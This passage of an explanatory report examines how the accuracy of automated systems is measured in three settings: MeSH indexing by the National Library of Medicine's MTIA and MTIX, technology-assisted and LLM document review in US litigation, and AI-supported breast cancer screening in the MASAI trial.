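The first two rows describe the same system, and their recall differs by at least 26 points. One reason is that curators judged MTIA by the title and abstract, the only text it had, whereas the original indexers had read the whole article. Many of the terms MTIA missed were check tags, which label the species, sex and age group of the subjects. Authors often give these details only in the full text. The other reason is that the curators started from MTIA's list and corrected it, so any omission they overlooked did not lower its measured recall. When the Library told searchers in 2022 that they could trust automated indexing, it relied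 on the higher pair of figures and limited the claim to what an article's title and abstract say.

The Library also tested the reference standard used to evaluate MTIX. It ran the system on 185 recent articles and asked indexers, who had the full text, to rate each disagreement with the original indexing. They could rate a term that MTIX had added as wrong, partly right (in one of two ways), or as good as or better than something in the original. They could rate a term that MTIX had left out as a real omission, a concept that other terms covered fully or in part, or one that the first indexer should not have included.

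Of every 100 terms MTIX assigned, 72 matched the original indexing and 28 did not. The indexers rated almost two thirds of the unmatched terms as equivalent or better, about a quarter as partly right and 12% as wrong. Counting the equivalent or better terms as correct raised precision to 88%, and also giving partial credit for the partly right terms raised it to 92%. These figures are approximate, because the rounded shares would give a precision closer to 90% than 88%.

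Recall barely changed, because almost two thirds of the missing terms were real omissions. An extra term is often a matter of judgment, since the vocabulary offers several ways to describe the same idea. But when a concept is missing, usually no other term on the list covers it. MTIX's terms are therefore mostly relevant, but its list is incomplete.

Re-judging takes little work and shows how many apparent errors are real, but it favours the system. Every disagreement is first counted as an error, and the indexers can only confirm or overturn that judgement, so the system's scores cannot fall. Nobody re-examined the terms on which MTIX and the original indexer agreed, or considered concepts that both had missed. Blind coding by experts, as in the Bureau's test, avoids these problems but takes much more work, and for MeSH the experts would also have to agree on how many minor topics to include.

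The Library then applied the results to its larger test. The National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from February 28, 2024 NLM Office Hours* (2024) estimates that MTIX has a true precision of about 90% and a recall of about 77%. The precision figure is consistent with the re-judging. The recall figure seems high, because it is five points above the raw score, while re-judging had added two points, or three with partial credit.

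### Why the old system left so much out

MTIA worked mainly from a dictionary of terms, synonyms and trigger words. It searched each article's title and abstract for these words, ranked the matching terms by how often and where the words appeared, and applied hundreds of rules that people had written over the years. For example, "patients" normally triggered the term *Humans*, but a rule blocked this in veterinary journals.

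Without restrictions, the algorithm could assign two or three times as many terms as a human indexer, and at one point it added every country that an abstract mentioned, sometimes 20 or 30 of them. The Library tuned MTIA for precision because it preferred a short, reliable list to a long one with more mistakes. MTIA typically assigned seven or eight terms, well below the human range.

MTIX is a machine learning system that, according to the Library's written answers, averages the predictions of three neural networks. The networks use an article's title, abstract and journal name. The Library trained MTIX on millions of articles that people had indexed, so it can recognise *Hip Fractures* in "fractures of the femur and hip", where the words are out of order. It can also predict some terms that only the full text would confirm, because the people who indexed the training articles had read them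 in full.

Suppose a human indexer gave an article 13 terms. At the rates in the larger test, MTIA would find about six of them and add two others, while MTIX would find about nine and add three others. MTIX adds slightly more unmatched terms per article, despite its higher precision, because it assigns more terms overall. For most searchers, the extra matches outweigh the extra unmatched terms, particularly as most of the unmatched terms are acceptable. With MTIX, F1 rose from 58% to 74% overall, from 62% to 87% for check tags and from 67% to 88% for publication types.

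The upgrade did little for articles that MTIA had already indexed. The Library's help desk told Wilson that it does not go back and index old citations automatically. MTIA indexed all journals for two years, at around a million articles a year, so roughly two million articles probably still have its shorter lists of terms, except where a curator has added to them. The Library could in principle run MTIX on these articles. It included 15 automatically indexed articles in its evaluation to check that MTIX's terms would be better than MTIA's, but did not present the result.

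### Nothing to learn new terms from

The Library updates MeSH every year as medicine changes. MTIA could handle a new term as soon as staff added the word and its synonyms to the dictionary. MTIX needs many examples of articles with and without the term, which the Library's indexers used to produce in their daily work. That supply stopped after April 2022, when people no longer indexed in large numbers. In the February 2024 session, the Library's Alex Sticco called this the "Achilles heel" of machine learning.

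Automated indexing is a poor substitute for human indexing as training data, because MTIX would learn its own and MTIA's omissions and mistakes. In 2018 the National Library of Medicine began to label each record as automated, curated or fully human, partly, it said, because researchers who train algorithms need to know which records people had indexed alone. The Library kept automatically indexed records out of MTIX's training data. MTIA had no such protection, because it borrowed terms from similar articles already in PubMed. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues found that MTIA had indexed an article on undernutrition in older Ethiopians with *Infant, Newborn*, probably because most of the similar articles were about babies.

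In 2022 the Library planned to build new training sets from articles indexed by people. By February 2024 it still could not supply enough examples for new terms, so it assigned those terms by word matching and hand-written rules, much as MTIA had done. It also said it would experiment that year with ways to generate training data, possibly using other AI. There has been little sign of a solution since. Giustini and colleagues' review, which covers work up to 2025, still describes MTIX as needing human curation to learn new terms, and the Library's introduction to indexing still gives the training years as 2007 to 2022.

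Paying people to index a random sample would only partly help, because it would include few articles that need rare terms, just as random samples miss rare injury codes. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $10 per article for human indexing. Indexing 50,000 articles a year would therefore cost about $500,000 and produce only about five examples of a new term that fits one article in 10,000. A targeted search would find more examples, but people would also need to index some similar articles that the term does not fit.

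New terms are hard to index correctly even when they have a definition. MeSH added *Overdiagnosis* in 2021 for diagnoses that are technically correct but do not benefit the patient. According to *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs*, 26.8% of the articles with this term were about something else. Gram, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in use of the new MeSH term "overdiagnosis"* that the misindexed articles often dealt with overtreatment, misdiagnosis or false positive results. Word matching will not reliably separate these ideas because authors use the words loosely.

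The use of established terms can also change over time. When asked in 2024 how far performance would have to fall before it acted, the Library said it had set no threshold because it did not expect a decline. It relies on thorough checks before each change to the system, regular tests, and reports from curators and users. But in 2022 one of its developers said that training data should go back no more than five or ten years, because the vocabulary and indexing rules change every year. By that standard, the last large body of human indexing will start to become out of date in 2027. A fixed limit on errors in the daily random sample would give the Library an early warning, provided the curators who check the sample do not start from the system's list of terms.

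### What searchers found

Much of the outside criticism comes from medical librarians, who design searches for doctors and researchers. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues drew a random sample of records that MTIA had indexed in February and March 2023 without human review. Two librarians read each title and abstract and wrote down the main concepts before looking at the MeSH terms. Of the 711 records they could assess, 47% had inadequate indexing, and 43% had no term for a significant concept. For instance, a study of flu vaccination after heart attacks and similar events had no term for cardiovascular disease.

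This can be consistent with the 86% recall that the Library reported for MTIA on titles and abstracts, because the librarians counted articles rather than terms, as the Library did. If an article has four main concepts, and each independently has an 86% chance of getting a term, all four will be present only 55% of the time. The other 45% of such articles would lack at least one, which is close to what the librarians found.

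The librarians were not trained indexers, and they did not first agree on each article's concepts. They also had no human-indexed articles for comparison, so their figures do not measure how much worse MTIA was than the human indexers it replaced.

Wilson looked at wrong terms rather than missing ones, using *Malus*, the term for apples and apple trees. Of 1,705 records given the term automatically without human review, 135 (7.9%) had nothing to do with the fruit. Most of the errors came from figures of speech such as "bad apples", and others from names such as Apple, Inc. More than 90% of the records were about apples, although Giustini and colleagues describe all 1,705 as figurative or name uses of the word. Because Wilson's sample left out records where MTIA correctly ignored the word, it shows how often the term was wrong once assigned, but not how often figurative uses misled the system.

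The Library replies that MTIX rarely makes this kind of mistake. Wilson's data give that claim some support, because all 82 records that MTIX had indexed were correct. With so few records, though, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%. The Library's older safeguard, a list of metaphor-prone terms for curators to check, evidently did not catch the 135 errors.

The evidence on populations is more worrying, because a missing check tag can remove a whole group of patients from a search. In a test of only 20 records, Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023), in *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, found that an early version of MTI tended to rank the *Male* tag above *Female* and to omit tags for older people. Giustini and colleagues also cite work showing poor indexing of research on intersex people. The Library's own figures show that MTIX performs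 less well for newborns, adolescents, young adults and people aged 80 and over. The Library explains that abstracts often don't distinguish these groups from neighbouring ones, and advises searchers to add broader terms and keywords.

Pharmacists have found that pharmacy journals are indexed with fewer terms than general medical journals and that relevant terms are missing. Some of this is unrelated to automation. According to Giustini and colleagues, MeSH has only 26 terms specific to pharmacy, compared with 94 for nursing and 145 for dentistry. But automation may make the problem worse, because MTIX performs best where past indexers were consistent. The Library reports stronger results for organisms, chemicals, diseases and anatomy than for psychology, sociology, policy and research methods. In the weaker areas, it says, MTIX is more likely to omit a term than to assign a wrong one.

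The Library encourages users to report errors and has acted on their reports. Garlock and Amar-Zifkin note that, after complaints from librarians, the phrase "red flags" no longer produces the term *Emblems and Insignia*. In 2022 the Library pointed out that it had received only 147 reports of possible errors since the start of 2021, while indexing more than two million citations. The low number of reports is weak evidence of quality, because users may notice an absurd term in their search results but cannot notice an article that a missing term kept out.

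The National Library of Medicine wrote that its original research project would count as a success if searches worked at least as well as they did with terms assigned by people. The scores it later published for MTIA and MTIX measure agreement on terms, which is easier to count but further from what searchers need. Giustini and colleagues reviewed 64 publications, two thirds of them led by the Library's own researchers, and concluded that MTIX is much better than its predecessors but not yet fully equivalent to human indexing. They recommend retesting older search filters, including a widely used one that removes animal studies and may be less reliable for records indexed between 2019 and 2024. Amar-Zifkin and Landry are repeating the study of missing concepts on articles indexed by MTIX, this time with screeners who agree on the concepts first (*Assessing the performance of the National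 Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, 2026). They have not yet reported results.

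## Sorting documents for lawsuits and estimating what was missed

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, such as every email about a certain contract. Lawyers call this exchange discovery, and call a document that fits a demand responsive, or relevant. A large company may have to search millions of emails, chat messages and files. Its lawyer must certify that the response follows a reasonable inquiry, and the federal rules treat an incomplete answer as a failure to answer. They also require the effort to be proportionate to the case.

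Reading the documents is the most expensive part of discovery, according to *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (Guruli, 2026). One well-known test collection holds 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. At 22 seconds each, one person would need about 5,100 hours to read them. Many parties therefore use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and applies what it learned to the rest.

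The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Library of Medicine set their own criteria for automation, but in a lawsuit, a company may gain from finding fewer documents, since some could hurt its case, and its opponent can't see what it left out. The two sides therefore negotiate the criteria, and a judge settles any disagreements.

### From labelled examples to a discarded pile

In July 2026, the parties to an antitrust case against Zelis Healthcare and five health insurers agreed on a TAR protocol and asked the court to adopt it. Their *Joint Progress Report* (2026) sets out the steps.

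1. The parties agree on search terms, which narrow the files to the documents that the software will rank. People review videos, images and other files with too little usable text.
2. Lawyers who know the case label some documents as relevant or not relevant.
3. The model learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents.
4. Lawyers read down from the top of the ranking, and the model retrains on their decisions.
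5. They stop when relevant documents become scarce, and leave the rest unread.
6. They check random samples, including one from the unread documents.

This version is called continuous active learning, or TAR 2.0. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) presents a variant that can start from a single relevant document. In the older TAR 1.0, training ends before the model sorts the collection. For TAR 1.0, the Zelis protocol requires an expert to label a control set of 2,000 random documents, which is used to test the model but never to train it. Training continues until the model reaches 70% recall and 60% precision. If only 1% of the documents are relevant, the control set will contain about 20 relevant documents. A model that finds 14 of them has an estimated recall of 70%, but its true recall could be from 46%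 to 88%.

The protocol also allows lawyers to stop reviewing only when the last three or four batches, at least 1,000 documents in total, are no more than 10% to 15% relevant. This shows roughly what the next batch would yield, but not how many relevant documents remain further down the ranking. The model may also have ranked a whole group of relevant documents low because no lawyer had labelled one like them, which lawyers can discover only by sampling the unread documents.

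### What people find on their own

Lawyers are poor judges of how many relevant documents a search has missed. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested keyword search on almost 40,000 documents from a corporate lawsuit. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests. For each request, paralegals revised their searches until the lawyer who wrote it stated in writing that they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

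Blair and Maron then took random samples from the parts of the remaining database that seemed richest in relevant documents. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that they came from outside the search results. Average recall across the 40 requests measured was 20%. This was an upper limit, because the estimate left out relevant documents elsewhere in the database.

The lawyers had seen only the search results, of which 79% were relevant. The searches failed because nobody could foresee all the words used in the documents. Salton (1986) disputed the study's pessimism about full-text search, arguing that broader searches could have found more relevant documents, though they would also have returned more irrelevant ones.

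Blair and Maron's 20% is the recall of keyword search. People who read every document do better, but they often disagree about which ones are relevant. One measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, cite an overlap of 42% to 49% between professional assessors. In another study they cite, two teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation, and their overlap was 28%. The teams' recall was 77% and 84% when scored against a senior lawyer's rulings on their disagreements, but 49% and 53% when scored against the company's original production.

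### The 2011 comparison

Grossman and Cormack compared software-assisted and manual review on the Enron collection. They used data from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which research teams answered invented document requests.

For each request, law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents. The teams could appeal any judgement, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals. The judgements that stood after appeals were used to score both the teams and the original reviewers. Grossman and Cormack estimated from the sample how the reviewers would have done on the full collection.

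| Request | Recall: software-assisted | Recall: manual | Precision: software-assisted | Precision: manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
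| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The software-assisted teams read only 1.9% of the documents on average. Their advantage in average precision was statistically significant, but their advantage in average recall was not.

The manual precision of 5% makes the reviewers seem less accurate than they were. The figures for the first request imply that only about 2,500 documents, or 0.3% of the collection, were relevant. Reviewers who wrongly accept about 4% of the irrelevant documents will then collect some 36,000 of them, compared with the 1,900 relevant ones they find.

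For the last two requests in the table, Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the manual reviewers had rejected and the software-assisted teams had found. In their own judgement, 65% of the rejections were plain mistakes, such as rejecting an email whose sender planned to spend the morning shredding. Another 31% came from misreading the guidelines, and only 4% were debatable.

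The study has serious limits as evidence about TAR in general. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because those seemed most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack's own team at the University of Waterloo produced four of the five results. The study therefore shows what good software-assisted review can do, rather than what a typical law firm would get. The reference standard is also imperfect, because manual errors that nobody appealed counted as correct, which favoured the manual reviewers. But it may also have favoured the teams, who could consult the senior lawyer about what was relevant and had no reason to appeal mistakes they agreed with.

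At Waterloo, people read every document that the team submitted. The software alone decided only which documents nobody would read.

### Reading a sample of the discards

The elusion test estimates how many relevant documents a review discarded. The elusion rate is the proportion of discarded documents that are relevant. Suppose a review finds 30,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. Lawyers then read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find 6 relevant ones.

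- The elusion rate is 6 / 1,500, or 0.4%.
- The estimated number missed is 0.4% of 900,000, or 3,600.
- The estimated recall is 30,000 / (30,000 + 3,600), or about 89%.

Six is a small number, so another sample might easily have contained three or ten. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, or between 1,300 and 7,800 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 79% to 96%. This recall range treats the 30,000 as exact, although people also make mistakes on the documents they accept.

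An elusion rate as low as 0.4% means little without the number of relevant documents the review found. In each row below, the review discards 900,000 documents and has this elusion rate.

| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3,600 | 89% |
| 3,600 | 3,600 | 50% |
| 900 | 3,600 | 20% |

When relevant documents are rare, almost any large pile will be mostly irrelevant, however bad the search, just as a system that never answers "fracture" will be right about most injury reports. Rarity also means that lawyers must review a large sample to estimate what was missed, because few of the documents in it will be relevant. Blair and Maron sampled only the promising parts of their database for this reason.

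The Zelis protocol uses a fuller test, which also catches mistakes by the human reviewers. The test sample combines 400 documents that the review accepted, 400 that people read and rejected, and 1,200 that nobody read. A lawyer who knows the case judges all 2,000 without seeing which group each came from or how anyone labelled it before.

Suppose people read and rejected 60,000 of the 900,000 discarded documents, and nobody read the other 840,000. The lawyer confirms that 380 of the 400 sampled accepted documents are relevant. She also finds 12 relevant documents in a sample of 400 that people rejected, and 5 in a sample of 1,200 that nobody read.

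- Relevant documents found: 30,000 × 380 / 400 = 28,500.
- Missed by people: 60,000 × 12 / 400 = 1,800.
- Left unread: 840,000 × 5 / 1,200 = 3,500.
- Recall: 28,500 / (28,500 + 1,800 + 3,500), or about 84%.

Neither test covers documents that the search terms excluded before the software processed them. If the terms captured 80% of all relevant documents and the review found 84% of those, overall recall would be about 67%.

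### Bargaining over the criteria

Courts first accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) in 2012, when Judge Andrew Peck approved its use in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* over the plaintiffs' objection that it lacked accepted standards of reliability. Decover's *Generative AI* lists the safeguards in the protocol: a random baseline of 2,399 documents, seven rounds of training, disclosure of the documents used to start the training, and a final sample of the discarded documents. By 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck wrote that it was "black letter law" that courts would permit a party to use TAR. The *TAR Case Law Primer* (2023), from The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, reports that later cases dealt with harder questions about methods, metrics and validation.

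One of those questions is how much recall is enough. The Zelis protocol sets a target of 70%. A review that found 30,000 relevant documents could meet this target and still miss almost 13,000. Grossman and Cormack nevertheless considered about 70% the best one could reasonably expect, because reviewers disagree so much about relevance. The opponent also receives the relevant documents from the two samples of discards and can argue that they are new and important, even if the review meets the target. If recall falls short, the lawyers review more documents and repeat the test.

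Parties also argue about which measure to use and how large the sample should be. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), Sidley reports, they disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion, and whether to use a 98% confidence level with a 2-point margin of error or a 95% level with a 5-point margin. By the usual formula, the first option requires a sample of about 3,400 documents and the second about 385. If a review found 30,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000 others, two relevant documents in a sample of 385 discarded ones would mean recall could be anywhere from 64% to 98%.

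Who labels the documents may matter more than either number. The company's own lawyers usually do it, and if they define relevance too narrowly, the model will learn their definition. Checking a validation sample won't reveal the problem, because lawyers on the same side judge that sample too. Estimated recall could be 90% even though the opponent receives only half the documents it should.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) raised this concern in its case against Uber, described in eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). Uber's reviewers had marked about 10% of documents as relevant. Uber attributed this to broad search terms, while the FTC thought the reviewers were too strict. On 2 July 2026, Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant in the first training set.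 If the FTC could show that 30 of the 300 were relevant, this would imply that the reviewers had rejected nearly half of the relevant documents in that set. The court could then order Uber to retrain the model.

Hixson refused the FTC's other request, to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production deadline was 11 days away. An opponent who wants a stricter target has to ask for it early.

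Courts disagree about how much a party must disclose when the two sides have no agreement. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2025), the court wanted the protocol to "meaningfully address validation procedures", according to EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* (2025). Another 2025 ruling let Uber inspect samples of its opponents' social media activity and dispute what they had marked as relevant, partly because relevance can be subjective. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes the process. A year later, the FTC obtained a similar check on Uber.

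### Review by large language models

A language model can sort documents without labelled examples. Lawyers write a prompt describing what is relevant, and the model applies it to each document. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), by Robert Keeling and colleagues, compared one such tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, with human reviewers' decisions. Recall was 89% and precision 85%, though results varied by type of document. These figures measure agreement with human reviewers, so they have the same weakness as the National Library of Medicine's scores against its original indexing.

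*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, involved the same tool. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files to 204,444 documents and let aiR make the final decision on whether each was relevant. People checked samples from each category. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), which Peck co-wrote after leaving the bench, calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role. However, the plaintiffs never challenged that role, so the judge did not have to decide whether the model was accurate enough.

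The plaintiffs asked instead for the elusion estimates and error rates, and asked that LinkedIn stop using the keyword filter. Judge Laurel Beeler refused on 30 June 2026. The parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR, and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific gap in what LinkedIn produced or shown that its search terms were too narrow. As ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out, only LinkedIn has the data needed to measure elusion. Under the ruling, the plaintiffs must find other evidence of missing documents before they can see LinkedIn's elusion estimates.

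A week later, another judge in the same district approved a much more open agreement in *James v. Cerebras*. Each side must disclose its prompts, and any change to them within three business days, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). The parties must also sample the documents that the AI excludes, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of 2 points, and they expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%. That limit could be very weak. If the AI excluded 900,000 documents, the limit would allow 27,000 relevant ones to be missed, and a review that found 30,000 would have a recall of only 53%. A minimum recall would protect the opponent better.

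Judges have not settled whether a party must reveal its prompts when it hasn't agreed to. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, advise lawyers to treat prompts as work product, the confidential material they prepare for a case, which opponents generally cannot demand. Hixson rejected the work-product argument for Uber's training documents. Prompts have a stronger claim to protection than training documents because lawyers write them, but both define relevance for the model, so an opponent has the same reason to check them.

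## Replacing the second reader in breast cancer screening

The Bureau's experts, the Library's indexers and the lawyers in a discovery dispute all judged a system's answers by reading the same records themselves. Breast cancer screening has another check, because some of the cancers readers miss later cause symptoms, and a biopsy then confirms them.

Screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second radiologist therefore reads about 2,300 examinations for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

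Each examination ends in an all-clear or a call-back for further tests, which screening staff call a "recall". This is unrelated to recall as a measure of accuracy, which doctors call sensitivity. Here, sensitivity is the proportion of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the proportion of women without cancer who get the all-clear.

### One reader or two

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) began at four screening sites in southwest Sweden in April 2021. A computer randomly assigned each new examination either to standard double reading or to a four-step reading method that used Transpara, a commercial AI system.

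1. Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. If the score was 8 or more, the radiologist first read the images without help and then saw marks on suspicious areas.
4. Radiologists decided whether to call the woman back. Their instructions were to call back the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

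A radiologist still read every image, and the software determined only whether a second person would also look. It could not clear anyone or call anyone back, so the automated share was zero.

Lång and colleagues give the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
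| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Only 7% of examinations went to two radiologists, and these contained 85% of the cancers found. The table makes the scores look somewhat better than they are, since a cancer with a low score had only one reader to find it.

The number of readings fell by 44%, from 83,231 in the control group to 46,345. The time saved was probably less than 44%, because most of the readings avoided were second readings of easy images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in Germany spent a median of 16 seconds on images that software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified.

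A hospital can choose a more cautious threshold. Linköping University Hospital, which adopted Transpara in 2021, has two radiologists read every exam that scores 8 or more, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. Based on MASAI's figures, this threshold would add about 6,400 readings and reduce the saving in readings from 44% to about 37%.

### Why chance decided who got which method

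A shadow test can show which images a system would flag, but not how radiologists will behave once they see the scores or what will happen to the women afterwards. A randomised trial can show both. Chance alone decides which method each woman gets, so the two groups should have similar ages and risks, and any difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the method.

In the German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites, AI use was not randomly assigned. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for images already tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software, which had better tools for suspicious cases. This left too many of the likely cancers in the control group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that corrected for the radiologists' choices. The raw detection rates were 6.4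 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. The corrected rates were 6.7 and 5.7, so more than half of the estimated gain comes from the correction.

MASAI also allowed the researchers to halt the trial if detection in the AI group fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. When they checked, after 80,000 women had joined, the rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 with double reading, and the trial continued to about 106,000 women.

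### Cancers that appear between screenings

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. They make up about 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and tend to be aggressive. Screening aims to prevent deaths, but measuring its effect on deaths takes many years. Researchers therefore use interval cancers as a substitute, according to Lång, quoted in a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The detection rate is a poorer substitute because a system could find many slow-growing cancers and still miss the dangerous ones.

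Interval cancers also reveal mistakes that past reviewers made. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system on 115,973 old British mammograms. When they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, the system's sensitivity was 91%. No system can beat the original screening on this measure, because the original screening scores 100% by definition. When they also counted cancers found over the next 39 months, the system's sensitivity was 54% and the first radiologist's was 44%.

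Even this test somewhat overstates the system's performance. The system flagged 25% of the women who later had interval cancers, but it marked the exact lesion in only 58% of the cases it flagged. Testing on old images also can't show whether radiologists would have acted on the flags.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers saw signs of cancer in only 31%. Better reading can therefore prevent only a minority of interval cancers, which makes an improvement hard to detect even in a large trial.

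### What the final result means

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the full results. The table takes the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the numbers of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The numbers of cancers found at screening are calculated from the sensitivities.

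| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The MASAI researchers wanted to save work without missing many more cancers, so they set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest worsening they would accept in return for that saving. The margin was 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 extra per 100,000 women at the control group's rate. AI-supported reading would count as non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its interval cancer rate to the control group's lay below 1.20, and as superior if the whole confidence interval lay below 1.

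The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported method narrowly met the margin but did not show superiority. The best estimate is 12% fewer interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is accurate for the women in the trial, except that many interval cancers were never visible and so were not missed. The trial did not establish that the method itself reduces interval cancers.

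The same data would have failed a margin of 15%, so researchers who picked the margin after seeing the results could have decided whether the trial passed. The margin also prevents a trial from passing just because it is small. With a tenth as many women and the same ratio, the interval would run from about 0.34 to 2.25. The difference would still not be statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out a doubling of interval cancers.

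Lång and colleagues chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against the reading workload. Statistics can't determine whether that margin was right, and a programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably have chosen a smaller one.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Roughly two thirds of the rise therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the value of that part depends on what kinds of cancer they were.

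### Extra cancers, other scanners and new versions

Two randomly assigned groups of almost the same size should have about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had about 65 more diagnoses. Some women in the control group probably had cancers that this screening missed and the next would find. Other extra diagnoses may be of cancers that would never have caused harm. This is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

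The main worry is that AI leads radiologists to find more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never would. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. The German study also found more with AI, 1.4 per 1,000 women against 0.8. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, is more optimistic, because most of MASAI's extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds will help to settle this, because if AI mostly found cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group next time. There is still no direct evidence that AI-supported screening improves survival, according to *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*.

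MASAI used one model of scanner, one AI system and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. Kelly and colleagues' shadow test at 12 London sites shows why a new site needs its own checks. With a threshold based on images from 2016, Google's system would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The system separated cancers from normal images as well as before, so the problem was the threshold. After about two weeks the researchers reset it, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human readers' rates. The rates also varied so much from week to week that drift would be hard to spot.

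Results elsewhere are encouraging, but the evidence is weaker. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, while false alarms and workload fell. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises caution about such before-and-after comparisons and calls for a randomised trial in a second health system.

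Software is also updated faster than trials can test it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with version 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with the new version, while the share of interval cancers given that score was almost unchanged, at 45.0% and then 44.5%. The new version therefore agreed better with past radiologists but was no better at giving the top score to cancers they had not found. MASAI's researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms so that they can test new versions on them, though this won't show how radiologists respond to the new scores.

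### Images that nobody reads

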